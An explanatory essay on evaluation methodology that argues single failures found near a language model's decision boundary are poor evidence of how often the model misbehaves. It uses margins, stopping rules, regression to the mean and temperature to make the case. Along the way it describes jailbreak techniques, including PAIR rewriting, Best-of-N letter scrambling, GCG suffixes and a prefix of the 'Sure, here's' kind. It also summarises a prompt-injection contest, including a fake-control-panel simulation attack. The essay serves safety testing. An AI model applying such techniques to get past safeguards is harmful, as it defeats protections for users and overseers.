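# Why evidence from a model's decision boundary misleads about what the model will do

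## From one output to a claim about what a model will do

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt and produces a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test whether these models will behave in unwanted ways, such as explaining how to make a poison, deceiving the person a model is working for, or sabotaging a task. Much of what the testers report consists of particular prompts on which a model did something of that kind.

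Many of those prompts lie close to the model's decision boundary, the set of prompts at which the model is as likely to show the behaviour as not. A failure there proves that the behaviour is possible and helps to locate the point at which the model switches from one behaviour to the other. It is poor evidence of how often the model behaves that way on other prompts, but people often treat it as good evidence because they misunderstand what a single output is.

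### The probability behind an output

*Prεεmpt* (2025), a paper on removing sensitive details from prompts, formally describes how a language model generates text. The model itself is a deterministic function that takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate decoding step then picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats until it produces a special end marker. With random picks, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a set of instructions on the next.

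The behaviour probability, p, is the chance that a single run of the model, with the prompt and settings fixed, produces an output that shows the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They score each possible output 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, then define p as the average score over everything the model might write in reply to that one query. This average can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Many of the queries they tested had a p above zero but below 1%, and some of these were jailbreak attempts that looked like plain failures because the model refused nearly every time.

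One refusal is therefore unsurprising whether p is 0.001% or 40%. If the model gives one harmful answer, we learn little more than that p is above zero.

### Boundary, margin and input distance

At the decision boundary p is 50%. A natural way to measure how far a prompt lies from it is the margin m, the log-odds of the behaviour:

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The margin is zero at the boundary, positive where the behaviour is more likely than not, and negative where it is less likely. Solving for p gives the S-shaped logistic curve:

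p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and this shape causes much of the trouble with boundary evidence. Suppose a change of wording adds exactly 1 to the margin of every prompt.

| Margin before and after | p before | p after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 12% | 7 |
| −6 to −5 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.4 |

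In each row the change multiplies the odds by the same factor, e, or about 2.7. An evaluator who tries the wording on a prompt near the boundary will report a swing of 24 percentage points, while one who tries it on a distant prompt will struggle to detect anything. The swing in the first row is nearly sixty times the swing in the last. The last row's swing still matters, because over a million runs it raises the number of failures from about 2,500 to 6,700. But an evaluator couldn't estimate it from the first row without knowing the margins.

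Item response theory, long used in educational testing, uses the logistic curve to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of a question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI. In the standard version, the chance of success is the logistic function of a(θ − b), where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The margin here is a(θ − b), so it depends on both the model and the prompt, and retraining the model or rewriting the prompt can change it.

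A model can fail by having too much of a tendency as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a reckless model picks the chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10. The researchers therefore multiply two logistic curves to get a hill-shaped curve, with good performance in the middle and two boundaries, one on each side, where the curve crosses 50%.

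Researchers who work on refusals use a measure closely related to m. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which is about models that turn down harmless requests, defines a "refusal preference margin" as the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. A positive value means the model gives the refusal a higher probability. But the margin compares two particular texts, while the log-odds of refusing would have to include every way a model might refuse or comply.

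Input distance, unlike the margin, measures how much a prompt must change before the model's behaviour switches. The two measures can disagree. A prompt with a p of 0.1% has a margin of about −6.9, which looks far from the boundary, but adding a single sentence might switch the behaviour. Another prompt with a margin of −1 might keep the same behaviour under every small edit. If the decoding step always takes the most likely token, p is 0 or 1 for every prompt and the margin is infinite, so only input distance can distinguish prompts near the boundary from those far from it.

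*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how many ordinary prompts lie near the boundary. The researchers wrote 2,357 short dilemmas about everyday advice, each with two courses of action, and sampled 20 responses per dilemma from each of 25 models. Ten people also judged every dilemma. Even where the people were evenly split, the models' agreement with themselves from run to run stayed predominantly above 90%, which puts the margin beyond 2.2 in one direction or the other. The prompt told the models to commit to one course of action, which may have raised the figure. Advice about friendships and office disputes is also very different from requests for chemical weapons. Still, the researchers had checked that the scenarios were real dilemmas, and the models seldom varied their choices between runs.

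Near the boundary, even the model itself has trouble predicting whether it will refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to forecast their own refusals and sorted the requests by measured refusal rate, from "safe" (at most 20%) to "harmful" (at least 80%), rather than by how harmful they looked. The models became substantially worse at telling a coming refusal from a coming answer near the boundary, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. Some drop is unavoidable, because no one can reliably predict a single response to a request that the model refuses about half the time.

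### Can, tends to, will never

People use single outputs to support three claims about a model: that it can do X, that it tends to do X, and that it will never do X. These claims need quite different evidence.

The claim that a model can do X needs the least evidence. In its weakest sense, "can" requires only one prompt with a p above zero, so one output is enough if it is clearly a case of X. For skills, the word usually means more. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) take a capability to mean that the model would usually succeed if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. One correct answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show that, because it may be luck. One working recipe for a nerve agent comes much closer to showing it.

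A claim about what a model tends to do is a claim about frequency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model that knows how to guide someone towards a bioweapon but regularly declines has the capability without the propensity. The paper cites the European Union's code of practice for AI as one source that calls on evaluators to consider propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, has a chapter on them.

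A claim about what a model will do needs evidence from many prompts across the range the claim covers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed test item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be random variation in generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer. It proposes grouping items that share the same conditions and looking for a pattern across the group. The source of a pattern can still be uncertain. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that outputs under sampled conditions do not identify the disposition behind them, and that two models that behave alike in a test may behave differently outside it.

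The claim that a model "will never" do something needs the most evidence, and strictly speaking it is hardly ever true. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so p seldom reaches zero. An evaluator can hope to defend only an upper limit on p across a specified set of prompts. No number of clean runs can establish the absolute claim, because a single counterexample would refute it. The difference in scale between testing and deployment makes this worse. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

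The claim that a model "can" do something is about at least one case, and the claim that it "never" does is about all cases. The claim that it "tends to" falls between these two and is the hardest of the three to define precisely.

### What it is to have a disposition

To say that a model tends to do something is to ascribe a disposition to it, and philosophers have long argued about what such claims mean. In their usual example, a glass that has sat on a shelf since it was made is fragile, so its fragility cannot consist in anything it has done. The simplest account is the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) finds in Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine: a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. On this account, a fragile thing is one that would break if struck.

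Whether an object breaks when struck doesn't always show whether it is fragile. A well-wrapped glass survives a blow, though it is as fragile as before. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. An object can also mimic a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish near a person who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish they hear being struck. The dish ends up in pieces if struck, but it was never fragile. Both effects occur in language models. A filter that blocks dangerous answers masks any tendency the model has to write them, and a model that repeats a user's insults on request mimics a tendency to insult people.

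The usual reply is to specify the circumstances more precisely. The philosophers Choi and Gundersen hold that the wrapped glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Once the disposition is described this way, the simple analysis works again.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that specifying the circumstances in more detail will not rescue the analysis. Their best-known example is a very sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. The block would break in exactly those circumstances, but nobody would call it fragile. Manley and Wasserman call such a spot an Achilles' heel. The opposite case is a crystal glass that breaks however it is dropped, except in one peculiar way, and is still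 fragile. A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, may be an Achilles' heel in the model.

A fragile object must therefore be one that would break in more than one case, though it need not break in every case. Manley and Wasserman conclude that a thing is disposed to do M in C when it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific ways in which C can come about, where the suitable proportion depends on context. Their proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, since the more fragile glass would break in more of the cases. A single conditional can't explain this because it is either true or false, with no degrees in between.

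The standard objection, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody knows how to count the cases, since there are infinitely many and some surely deserve more weight than others. This is a serious problem for an account of the everyday word "fragile". Evaluators of language models, however, can choose the weights by stating a probability distribution over prompts. They have to do so, because most possible prompts are gibberish and would dominate a raw count.

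Chance adds a further complication. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter (2011) considers an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however it is dropped. If "would break" means "would break without exception", there is no case in which the object would break, though it is plainly fragile. One solution is to set two thresholds, one for how high the chance of breaking must be in a given case and one for how many cases must reach it. Vetter prefers to use a single proportion, the share of individual outcomes in which the object breaks.

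The choice matters in practice to anyone who tests a model. Suppose two models are tested on 100 equally common prompts. The first has a p of 1% on every prompt, while the second has a p of 100% on one prompt and zero on the other 99. Counting outcomes would not distinguish them, because both show the behaviour in one response in 100 on average. Counting prompts beyond the boundary would, because the second model has one and the first has none. A developer could fix the second model by dealing with that prompt, but the first has no such simple fix.

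A model's disposition, in the sense that matters for evaluation, is how often it shows a behaviour across a stated range of situations. This is the average of p, the probability of the behaviour on a given prompt, over that range, with common prompts weighted more heavily. The disposition is robust if the model stays on one side of the decision boundary across nearly all of the range.

### No rate without a range

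A rate of misbehavior is meaningful only if we know the range of prompts it covers. Suppose a model's probability of misbehaving, p, is 60% on a few awkward prompts and 0.1% on all others. If the awkward prompts make up 1% of what users send, the model misbehaves in 0.7% of responses. The same model misbehaves in 30% of responses on a test set that is half awkward prompts, and in 60% on a set that contains only awkward prompts.

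Measured rates vary just as much. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models would misuse dangerous tools if they had them. Under standard conditions, OpenAI's o3 did so in 2.2% of cases and its o4-mini in 7.8%. Under pressure, the rate among models with such low scores rose as high as 59.3%. Each rate is the propensity in one kind of situation rather than the model's single true propensity, and which one matters depends on where the model will be used.

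In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long or endlessly repetitive responses to random prompts, which they generated with the help of a second, "surrogate" model. Their estimates changed substantially when they swapped the surrogate, because this changed the prompts. They therefore define the probability of a behaviour as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and they warn against treating their figures as rates in actual use.

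The range also includes the format of the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise safety tests that describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do, because a model acting through software tools gets longer, messier inputs and has far more options. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. But Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap in chat alone, where models that described themselves as unimpulsive often recommended the impulsive option when given a concrete case.

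### What a search for failures can support

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Much of it involves trying jailbreaks, which typically alter a plainly harmful request, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". A judge then decides from the output whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for key phrases or another language model, and all of them make mistakes. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge records a success, under a stated rule that may allow one run per request or several hundred.

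*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a figure like that last one measures the model only when the investigators say what it is an estimate of. They must state what counts as success, what distribution of harmful requests they have in mind, and what the attacker may do. Otherwise the rate only describes what happened in one test. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, 160 "harmful" requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, with no jailbreak. Those rates are little evidence of danger, because the list included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of its ten requests about political activities a clear breach of OpenAI's policy.

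Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming used as an "existence proof", which is meant to find failures nobody had thought of and not to estimate a rate. Eshra and colleagues similarly write that automated searches concentrate on the prompts that work, so they show where and how a model fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

Suppose a red team finds a prompt on which the model complies in about half of its runs, so the prompt lies on the decision boundary. This shows that the model can comply and disproves any claim that it never will. Whether it is also any evidence of what the model tends to do depends on how the red team came to find that prompt rather than another.

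## Why searches for failures return cases that barely fail

A red team usually starts with a request that the model refuses and rewords it after each reply until the model complies. The team then records the prompt and moves on to the next request. Prompts found this way tend to lie near the decision boundary, many of them on the side where the model usually refuses.

### Stopping at the first success

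Automated searches follow much the same routine. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attacks. In one of these, PAIR, one language model rewrites the prompt, the target model answers it and another model judges the answer. Their version pursued three lines of rewriting for up to three rounds each, and could stop early once the judge recorded a success. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, use a cruder method that doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. They scramble the letters of a harmful request, capitalise some of them at random and send the result to the model. They try fresh scrambles until the model gives a harmful answer or they reach a limit, which was 10,000 attempts in their text experiments.

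An idealised search shows the effect of stopping at the first success. A tester starts with a prompt at a margin of −4, where the model complies in 1.8% of runs. Each rewording raises the margin by 0.5. The tester runs each version once and stops when the model complies.

| Margin of the prompt | p | Share of searches that end there |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2.5 | 1.8% to 7.6% | 16% |
| −2 | 12% | 10% |
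| −1.5 | 18% | 13% |
| −1 | 27% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 9% |
| 1 or more | 73% or more | 5% |

About 72.5% of these searches end on a prompt with a negative margin, meaning the model will comply less than half the time when the tester repeats the prompt. Most searches end between −4 and 2, because ending at −4 requires a success that occurs only once in 56 runs, and ending at 2 requires twelve misses in a row, four of them on prompts where the model complies at least half the time.

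Each of these searches ends with a harmful answer, so the success rate looks like 100%. If the tester ran each recorded prompt again, the model would comply about 31% of the time.

A tester who changes one word at a time will collect weaker cases than one who rewrites whole paragraphs, because smaller steps give more chances to get a failure by luck before the prompt reaches the boundary. If each rewording adds only 0.1 to the margin, the tester gets five times as many chances. Half of the searches then end on a prompt with a p of about 8% or less, and fewer than one in a thousand reach the boundary.

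The tester can fix this by requiring more than one success. Suppose the tester climbs in the original steps of 0.5 but runs each prompt ten times, and stops only when the model complies in all ten. The final prompt then works 90% of the time on average, and it falls below the boundary in fewer than one search in 10,000.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tried this rule on four real attacks. They point out that earlier work accepts a jailbreak after a single harmful verdict from the judge. When they accepted only prompts that had produced harmful verdicts in ten out of ten separate runs, the share that later passed ten further checks in a row rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Some of the luck this removed came from the judge, whose verdict on the same answer could vary. The test set was small enough that one prompt could move a result by 10 points, but the gain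 appeared in every combination of attack, model and judge they tried.

### Lucky finds

A search can also return weak cases without climbing. Suppose a tester runs each of 1,000 prompts once. The model misbehaves 2% of the time on 990 of them and 90% of the time on the other 10. The tester should expect about 20 failures from the large group and 9 from the small one. When the tester reruns those 29 prompts, the model misbehaves on only about 30% of them.

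The model is the same in both runs. The tester kept the prompts on which the model had just misbehaved, and for two thirds of them the misbehavior was a fluke. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next result is usually less extreme, because the luck doesn't repeat.

The size of the drop depends on how much p varies from prompt to prompt. A prompt gets into the collection with probability p, and it then repeats with probability p, so the expected rate on the rerun is

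average of p² / average of p

which is the same as the average of p plus its variance divided by its average. If every prompt in the pool had the same p, the finds would be no more dangerous than the prompts that the tester threw away. If every p were either zero or one, each find would repeat without exception. In the example the average is 2.9% and the rerun rate is 30%, so a find is about ten times as likely to fail as a prompt from the pool at large. It is real evidence of weakness, but much weaker evidence than one harmful answer suggests.

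Rerunning each prompt in the collection once also helps identify the ones that reliably make the model misbehave. Prompts on which the model misbehaves 90% of the time make up 31% of the collection, but 95% of the eight or nine prompts on which it misbehaves again. The reruns add only 29 runs to the 1,000 used in the search.

Hughes and colleagues sampled new responses to scrambled prompts that had once produced a harmful one. Under ordinary random decoding, most of the new responses were harmless. When the decoder almost always chose the most likely token, some prompts nearly always worked and the rest nearly always failed. The researchers concluded that the method exploits randomness in the system more than it finds reliable weaknesses.

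A much larger rerun came from a public contest in indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, including the one each attack had originally worked on. Many failed the second time on that original model. The repeat rate was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, and about the same for some of the weakest models in the contest.

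That is better than the 30% in the worked examples. One likely reason is that many contestants wrote elaborate fake documents and system messages instead of adjusting a prompt word by word, so they took larger steps. Each attack got only one rerun per model, which is enough to estimate a repeat rate for a group of attacks but gives little information about any single one.

### Test sets made of old failures

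Developers often build test sets from prompts their models handled badly, so these sets overrepresent difficult cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, includes a benchmark built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, broke the rules on sexual content in 5.2% of the relevant conversations. OpenAI also had the new model rewrite the last reply in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and used the results to forecast a rate of 0.07% in everyday use. The benchmark rate is more than seventy times as high. This ratio is rough because the forecast relies on automatic labels of limited precision, but OpenAI warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent average traffic.

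The same selection can make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose a developer tests a successor on the 29 finds from the earlier example. Like the old model, the successor misbehaves 2% of the time on 990 prompts and 90% of the time on the other 10, but its ten weak prompts are unrelated to the old model's. On the 29 finds, the old model misbehaves 30% of the time and the new one 3%. The successor looks ten times safer, although the two models misbehave equally often across all 1,000 prompts.

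Successive models from one developer surely share many weaknesses, so the illusion will be smaller in practice, but it does appear in a published comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI calls expected given how the prompts were made. A separate test used attackers that could probe each model over several turns and adapt their strategy to its responses. Astra did better there too, and that result is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts.

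### Why there is usually a failure nearby

The stopping rule explains where a search ends if it gets near the boundary, but not how searches get that far when many begin with an ordinary prompt on a model that rarely misbehaves. Research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture, produced an answer for that simpler kind of system.

In the 2010s researchers found they could make a good classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. Many were baffled by these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, because the same classifiers made few mistakes on ordinary photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples were unsurprising, given how often the classifiers mislabeled pictures with random noise.

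Their argument treats a picture as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each pixel value. Someone adds Gaussian noise, which means that every value shifts by an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat and lies at distance d from the clean picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. The share u of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong is therefore the chance that this variable exceeds d. Solving for d gives

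d = −s Φ⁻¹(u)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is negative when u is below one half, so d comes out positive.

If one noisy picture in a million causes an error, the boundary lies at a distance of 4.75s. The typical length of the noise is s√n, or 100s in 10,000 dimensions. The nearest error is thus about 21 times closer than a typical noisy picture, even though it would take a million noisy pictures to expect one error. This is possible because nearly all of the noise goes in directions that make no difference, while a search can move only in the direction that leads to the boundary.

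In this setting, making a model much more reliable moves the boundary very little. Cutting the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion makes random failures a thousand times rarer, but it moves the boundary only from 4.75s to 6s, so someone searching for a failure has to go about a quarter farther.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers for two standard collections of photographs. For each test picture, they measured how much noise it took to produce errors 1% of the time, then searched for the closest error they could find. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. In one case, noise made the classifier label a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of trials. The formula predicted that the nearest image labeled as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.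 The search also found a different wrong label at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality establishes part of the argument without assuming that the boundary is flat. If the error rate in noise is u, and u is below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −sΦ⁻¹(u) of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. A flat boundary is the most favourable case for the classifier. The theorem applies to the noisy pictures, however, and does not guarantee an error close to the clean picture. Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary assumption failed for one classifier of handwritten digits, which special training had made more robust to small deliberate changes but no better in noise.

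### From pixels to words

The formula for d doesn't apply to text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. We therefore can't add Gaussian noise to a prompt or follow a straight line from one prompt to another.

A weaker version of the argument does. Distance between texts can be the number of tokens that differ. Suppose someone fills each of n positions with an independently chosen random token, and the model fails on a share u of the resulting texts. A standard result in probability, McDiarmid's inequality, then implies that the average number of token changes between a random text and the nearest failure is at most

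√(n ln(1/u) / 2)

For a text of 10,000 tokens and one failure in a million, the limit is 263 tokens, less than 3% of the text. For a prompt of 100 tokens it is 26, about a quarter of the prompt, which is hardly nearby. The assumption of independent tokens is also badly wrong for real language, where each word depends on the others, and the nearest failure may be gibberish that no user would type. So the mathematics makes nearby failures plausible in long inputs but gives little evidence either way about short ones.

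A Best-of-N search tries many versions of a request with scrambled letters and stray capitals, all still readable and close to the original. When Hughes and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each unaltered request once, it gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. When they tried up to 10,000 scrambled versions of each request, they got at least one harmful answer for 78% of them. Part of that rise comes from repetition, because even an unlikely failure will probably occur given enough attempts. But the scrambling also contributes. On the three models for which they give figures, 500 scrambled versions produced harmful answers to at least 3.5 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the plain wording.

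Tests of newer models also turn up failures that are rare per attempt but that a search can find. In the prompt-injection contest, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern for Shade, an automated attacker. Single attempts seldom worked in any field, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations and some other areas. For biological and chemical requests, it succeeded in fewer than half. Neither set of results shows how much of the prompt the attackers had to change, so both fit the geometric account but would also fit if the failures were far from the starting prompts and the attackers were good at reaching them.

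### Finds that lie far past the boundary

This argument depends on the search moving in small steps, or drawing at random, and stopping as soon as it finds a prompt that works. Other searches can return jailbreaks that make the model fail nearly every time.

A search can get past cases that barely fail by continuing after it finds the first failure. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of tokens to a request and changes them step by step to make a compliant opening more likely. In an experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, the researchers ran 500 steps for each request and then sampled a single response to the final prompt. That response is in effect a rerun, so a lucky answer during the search can't inflate the score. The final prompt may also be well past the boundary, since the search kept trying to make a compliant opening more likely.

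The search may also fall short, because it optimizes for a compliant opening as a proxy for a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps against three models and took one response per request. A judge that looked for specific and convincing answers counted between 18% and 34% of the requests as successes, depending on the model. If the search had reliably driven p close to one, those figures would have been near 100%.

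Success across many requests, scenarios or models is a better sign of a strong attack. Suppose a template adds 6 to the margin of any request it wraps. A request that starts at −5 ends at 1, where the model complies 73% of the time, while one that starts at −2 ends at 4, where it complies 98% of the time. A template that works on the hardest requests therefore gives easier ones a larger margin. In the prompt-injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified a group of 63 almost identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. Luck on single runs is unlikely to explain such widespread success.

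The contest also shows that an attack can land near one model's boundary and far past another's. The rerun included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A difference in starting margins could produce the same pattern. If a scenario has a margin of −8 for Opus and −5 for another model, an attack that adds 8 just reaches the boundary on Opus but takes the other model to a margin of 3 and a p of 95%. Contestants could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on the next, which may have raised the transfer rates.

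Developers deliberately search for broad attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6, and it says it also reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. Other searches target whole categories of prompts that make a model fail, which can support a much broader claim than any single prompt.

Reproducing an attack may not involve rerunning the prompts it originally found. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks, 8 of them from the text of the papers alone, and compared each one's success rate with the original figure. This tests whether a new search with the same method succeeds on a similar share of requests. A method could pass this test even if most of the prompts it originally found would fail on a second run, because the new search would also find prompts that succeed by luck.

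The only way to learn whether a particular prompt is a fluke is to run it again, and ten runs are usually enough to tell a prompt with a high p from one with a low p. A prompt with a p of 95% works at least eight times out of ten in 99% of these tests, while one with a p of 30%, roughly the average in both worked examples, does so in fewer than 0.2%.

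## How random sampling turns a small probability into an observed failure

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the decoder samples. The temperature and the number of runs largely determine whether an evaluator sees a behaviour that a model rarely shows.

### Temperature

Before the decoder picks a token, the model computes a score for each candidate, called a logit. The decoder divides every logit by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose a model has only two options, to comply or to refuse, and settles the matter with a single token. The log-odds of complying equal the difference between the two logits, so dividing the logits by T divides the log-odds by T as well. A prompt with a margin of m at T = 1 therefore has a margin of m/T at any other temperature, and

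p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

| Margin at T = 1 | p, greedy decoding | p at T = 0.5 | p at T = 1 | p at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 12% |
| −1 | 0 | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.97% | 98% | 88% |

At a margin of −4, the model complies in 1.8% of runs at T = 1 and in 0.03% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, so does p. A temperature of zero usually means greedy decoding, in which the decoder always takes the token with the highest logit, so the model never complies. In 1,000 runs of this prompt, a tester should expect about 120 harmful answers at T = 2, 18 at T = 1 and most likely none at T = 0.5.

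Under greedy decoding, the model refuses prompts at margins of −0.1 and −8 every time, but at T = 1 it would comply with the −0.1 prompt in nearly half of its runs.

Raising the temperature moves every p towards 50%, so prompts below the boundary fail more often and prompts past it fail less often. These effects can cancel out, so the average failure rate need not rise. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 risky prompts, running each prompt many times, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The average failure rate changed little for three of the models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, it fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. But most of that model's failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text, which Broadwater counted as a failure, so the drop may have little to do with harmful answers.

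The formula m/T is exact only for a single choice between two tokens. A real response involves hundreds of choices among many thousands of tokens, and an early choice changes the probabilities of all later tokens. The formula still shows why an evaluator who measures p at one temperature can't assume it will be the same at another.

### How often a single run misleads

A single run is least informative near the boundary. If one of two outcomes has probability p, the chance that a run shows the more common outcome is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. That is 98% when p is 1.8%, but only 50% at the boundary. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 3.5% when p is 1.8% and reaches its maximum of 50% at the boundary.

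In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often random sampling affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random picks) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model then labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

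Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Some of these requests switched only between a refusal and a partial answer. Larsen's average across the models was 24.9% when partial answers had their own label, 17.8% when they counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

Flips became more common as the temperature rose. Over five seeds, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single run matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 90.3% at temperature 1, and 92.5% with all the temperatures pooled.

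These figures make single runs look more reliable than they are, because each run is also counted in the majority it is compared with. If a prompt on the boundary has two equally likely outcomes, an average of 69% of the runs in a set of five will match that set's majority, but a new run will match it only half the time.

Larsen also gave each request a stability score, the share of its 20 responses that received the most common label. The 112 copyright requests had an average score of 0.57, and the models complied with them 46% of the time. The 15 self-harm requests averaged 0.99. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm, but that it is less obvious whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. The categories came from keyword matching, and 15 requests is a small group, but the gap is very large. An evaluator could learn much more from one run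 of a typical self-harm request than from one run of a typical copyright request.

Larsen also found that the requests a model complied with more often were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Part of this correlation comes from how the stability score is calculated. The score can reach 1 if a model never complies with a request, but if it complies 30% of the time, the most common label can cover at most 70% of the responses. Because the models refused most requests, compliance rates varied almost entirely between 0 and 50%, where more compliance lowers the highest possible score. On a set of requests that models usually answer, the same arithmetic would push the correlation in the positive direction.

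### Why greedy decoding can still vary

At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to only 73% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%, even though the decoder makes no random choices at that setting and the seed should make no difference. In nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0, all five responses were identical but the judge labelled them inconsistently.

The variation in the responses probably comes from rounding. A graphics chip usually processes several prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because the chip rounds each sum, a different order can change the last digits of the logits. For example, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one greedy response from Qwen3-8B changed at its 58th token when the system processed eight copies of the prompt instead of one.

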